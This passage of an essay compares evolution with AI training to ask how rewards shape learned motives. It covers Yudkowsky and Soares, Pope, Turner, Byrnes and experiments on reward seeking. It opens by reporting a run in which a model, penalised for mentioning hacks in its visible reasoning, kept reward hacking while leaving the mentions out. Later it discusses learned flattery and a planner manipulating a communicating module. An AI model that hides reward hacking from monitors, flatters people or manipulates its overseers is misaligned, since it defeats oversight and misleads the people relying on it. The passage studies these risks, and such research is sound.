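If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, but not that the penalty caused the additional hacking, which the ordinary task reward might have encouraged anyway.

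The model could reduce the penalty by leaving out certain words while continuing the hacks. Similarly, Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey could end the penalty for seeing a predator by turning away from it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the model's case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

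### Evolution as a warning

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to do something does not make it want what its developers want. Their main example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced animals that pursue other things. An online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels to explain why. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to reproduce would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter without a brain capable of this, so selection favoured an urge to hoard nuts. Similarly, a liking for sweetness led people to nutritious food until they could manufacture sweets.

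Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a neural network to improve its score, to favour similar urges in AI systems. Many motives can produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red, which might end up preferring bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks.

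Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people showed little enthusiasm when sperm banks offered them the chance to have hundreds of offspring. In an informal poll of more than 1,500 people, about half would not pay a dollar for a million children to carry one of their chromosomes. A parent passes on 23 chromosomes to each child, so the offer was equivalent to about 43,000 children. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents were not a representative sample and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

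The optimal rewards problem supports part of this argument, since even a perfect outer search can give a limited learner a reward that differs from fitness. If the learner then becomes more capable or its environment changes, the same reward may serve fitness badly. But the theory doesn't show that the resulting gap will be large or dangerous.

In one of the book's examples from AI, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute language models' tendency to flatter people to training that often reinforced flattery. If they are right, the reward itself was wrong, and the models learned the behavior it reinforced. That is a serious failure, but it does not show that a model trained on the right reward would acquire the wrong motives.

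### How evolution differs from AI training

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution and AI training work too differently for this kind of inference. Pope mainly disputes the "sharp left turn", a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable and that methods for keeping them safe will then fail. He applies the same objection to the claim that evolution shows AI systems will acquire the wrong values.

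Evolution changes genes only slightly from one generation to the next, while each animal learns throughout its life. Pope assumes that a human brain updates twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. When a person dies, what they learned is lost, except for what others have picked up through culture. AI developers instead use most of their computing power to train a single large model directly, and they keep the result. The table compares both processes with the reward searches engineers have run.

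| | Evolution | Ordinary AI training | Search for a reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What selection or training changes directly | Genes | The model's own parameters | The reward function |
| Learning between changes to the genes or reward | A lifetime | Not applicable if the reward is fixed | Usually a full training run |
| What happens to learned behaviour | Death erases it, apart from culture | The model keeps it | The next learner usually starts again |
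| Correction during learning | None from evolution | Developers can test the model and change its training | Developers can intervene, but many searches use only the results |

Pope also objects to treating modern people as learners that evolution trained in one environment and released into another. People today have learned from modern food and society since birth, so Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. Their different behaviour is poor evidence of what a single trained model will do when its surroundings change.

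These differences greatly weaken the analogy for ordinary training but weaken it less for reward searches. Eureka, for example, trained a new policy with each reward program, though it ran far fewer trials than evolution, and its developers chose the score and could inspect the winning program. But if a machine searches for a reward that a new learner then uses in a different environment, the process closely resembles the one that gave people a taste for sweets.

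Pope's critics think the essay claims too much. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history doesn't make the rest of evolution irrelevant to AI. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* argues that Pope's account of evolutionary history is misleading, including the claim that what each generation of animals learns is lost.

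Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested in 2022 that animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection, because breeders choose their goal and can watch their progress. The breeding experiments are somewhat encouraging, since Garland's High Runner mice did come to run much farther. They also show the limits of selecting on a score, since few of these mice would work for the chance to run briefly.

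Researchers have begun to measure such effects directly in AI training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common, much as geneticists measure selection on an animal trait. Apollo Research and OpenAI have developed a test of whether models come to care about pleasing whatever grades them. They use invented documents to teach a model what its grader and another authority each like, then see which one the model favours after different amounts of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. One negative result is weak evidence about other models, but tests like this can reveal differences between training methods that an analogy with evolution cannot.

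### Simple circuits and learned values

In *Human Values and Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that genes cannot directly make a person value something as abstract as honesty. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, because the relevant nerves develop in predictable places. But each brain learns its own concept of honesty, so genes cannot specify in advance which connections will represent it. Turner concludes that genes specify simple reward circuits and that people learn most of their values.

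Turner and Pope developed this idea in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They argue that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. A child who tastes juice after reaching for a cup becomes more likely to reach for cups, and may come to want juice without ever having reward as a goal. Values therefore depend heavily on what a learner was doing and thinking when the rewards arrived.

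Byrnes agrees that genes cannot point to very specific concepts, and applies this to social status in *I don't think that theory [social status] explains quite as much as those people think it does*. But Byrnes gives the inherited circuits a much larger role. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains how Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns from experience. The steering subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* traces all human desires, even the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to innate drives in the steering subsystem.

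In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes asks what reward would make a young bird learn to sing well. If better singing always earns more reward, a poor singer has little reason to practise, but if practice is more rewarding when the singing is worse, the bird has no reason to improve. Birds avoid this conflict by using two separate signals, neither of which matches the overall aim of becoming a good singer. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward for better singing, while the part that controls how the bird spends its time gets more reward for practising when the song is poor.

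Turner and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about how strongly the reward circuits determine what people end up wanting. If Turner is right, developers should pay most attention to what an AI system experiences and which of its thoughts the reward strengthens, but if Byrnes is right, they should study how innate drives work and write better reward functions. Twin studies cannot resolve this disagreement because they measure why people differ, whereas Turner and Byrnes disagree about how circuits that almost everyone shares produce values.

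In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls for research on rewards that would not make a powerful agent ruthless. *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* suggests that human social instincts prove such rewards are possible, because people who learn from these instincts can care about others. Byrnes has proposed, for example, that people have an innate reward for being liked or admired. But writing an equivalent in code is an unsolved problem, according to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. Byrnes titled a July 2026 essay *RL & Search Is a Terrifying Way to Build AGI* (artificial general intelligence).

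The human example also offers limited reassurance, because social instincts evolved among people of roughly similar abilities who depended on one another, and some people are ruthless anyway. A system far more capable than the people around it might respond differently to the same rewards. A commenter on Byrnes's call for a new field adds that maximising any single number hard enough tends to produce extreme solutions, so a reward function would need to be one safeguard among several.

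### Evolution also shapes how animals learn

A focus on reward can obscure other things that evolution builds into a learner. Rats that become ill after drinking flavoured water learn to avoid the flavour, even if the illness begins much later. When lights and sounds accompany the drink, the rats still associate their illness with the flavour. The illness is the same punishment whatever caused it, so reward alone cannot explain why the rats correctly pick the flavour.

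In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) simulated how such learning could evolve. An agent had ten steps to reach a target, and the closer it got, the higher its reward at the end. Each agent saw the target's position through a randomly rotated view, so it had to learn which movements would bring it closer. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed more than 3,000 attempts to do this well.

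Arnold and colleagues then let 100 agents evolve for 1,500 generations. Agents could inherit the standard algorithm, and mutations could add circuits that adjusted the agent's neural network in response to what it saw and did. These circuits had no access to the reward. At first the agents learned from reward, then the new circuits began to help, and after about 100 generations the circuits accounted for almost all the learning. Agents from the end of the main run scored above 0.9 out of 1 within five attempts and had finished learning by the tenth, over 300 times faster than the standard algorithm. Switching off reward learning did not affect their performance.

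The agents had evolved a learning method suited to this one problem. They began by moving in similar directions wherever the target was, then curved towards it. When an agent steps in a known direction, the target appears to shift, and the direction of that shift shows how the agent's view is rotated. The agent can therefore learn the rotation in one or two steps, when learning it from a score alone would take many attempts.

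Evolution still depended on reward. When Arnold and colleagues evolved a population without reward learning from the start, it made no progress in 1,500 generations. Early agents learned useful behaviour from rewards, and later agents could then evolve to acquire that behaviour more quickly by other means.

The experiment used a simple task and some unrealistic shortcuts. Many mutations, for example, moved a child's circuits towards what its parent had learned, which biological mutations do not do. Even so, it shows a limitation of the optimal rewards problem, which holds the learner fixed while searching over rewards. If evolution can also change the learning rule, an animal's current rewards may be partly left over from an earlier stage of its evolution. Better learning rules could reduce AI developers' need for extra rewards, but would also leave developers with less to inspect. Changing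 the reward function also cannot correct an agent that no longer learns from reward.

### Inexact rewards and mixed populations

The genetic theory suggests that developers can get a reward slightly wrong, but only if fitness is the standard. Animals survive and reproduce with different drives, and in the earlier example of stabilising selection, a rat one standard deviation from the best novelty drive lost only about 2% of its fitness. But a small loss of fitness can include outcomes that people would consider unacceptable.

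Suppose an unusual drive causes 1 in 1,000 animals to make a fatal mistake before breeding, and has no other effect. It reduces fitness by 0.1%. In a population with an effective size of 250, chance tends to outweigh selection when a trait reduces fitness by less than roughly 0.2%, so the drive could easily persist. If an AI system made an equally serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a developer running a million tasks a day would have 1,000 such mistakes daily.

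Some differences may also persist because mutation supplies harmful variants faster than selection removes them, so persistence alone doesn't show that a difference is harmless. The computer experiments give more direct evidence of tolerance, but their results vary. Sorg and colleagues could round the weights of one reward function with almost no loss, whereas only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped in the 2009 world. Developers would have to test the tolerance of each reward separately and measure the harms that matter to people as well as the average score.

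Another possible lesson is that a population of agents with different rewards would be safer than one whose agents all have the same reward. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that giving agents complementary rewards could make up for the weaknesses of each, but proposes experiments and reports no results. Liu and colleagues found that different rewards can help team members specialise, but they measured performance on a shared objective, not protection against harmful behaviour.

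Natural diversity is weak support for the idea, because selection did not maintain that diversity to keep the population safe. Rare robot foragers benefited from the trackers' patience, and rare types of fly larva probably benefited from weaker competition for food. The coexisting prey lineages may have lasted partly by chance, and *Habitats* kept a variety of rewards because its search was designed to favor variety.

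Whether giving AI agents different rewards makes a system safer depends on what counts as failure. Suppose that each reward has a 10% chance of being harmful. If ten agents share one reward, the chance that all of them are harmful is 10%. If they have different rewards that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. This would help greatly if the agents monitor a system and one sound monitor is enough to raise the alarm. But the chance that at least one agent is harmful rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which is much worse if a single harmful agent could cause a disaster. Rewards written by the same developers, or by the same language model, are also likely to share mistakes, which would reduce the benefit for monitors.

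Different rewards may be more useful when each has a specific purpose, as in birdsong. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes suggests that the part of an AI system that talks to people should have its own reward for clear and honest communication, unaffected by whether the system's plans succeed. A system with a strong drive to build a better solar panel would then have less reason to mislead people about its design. Byrnes acknowledges that the planning part might learn to manipulate the communicating part, so developers would have to establish good motives before the planner could do so.
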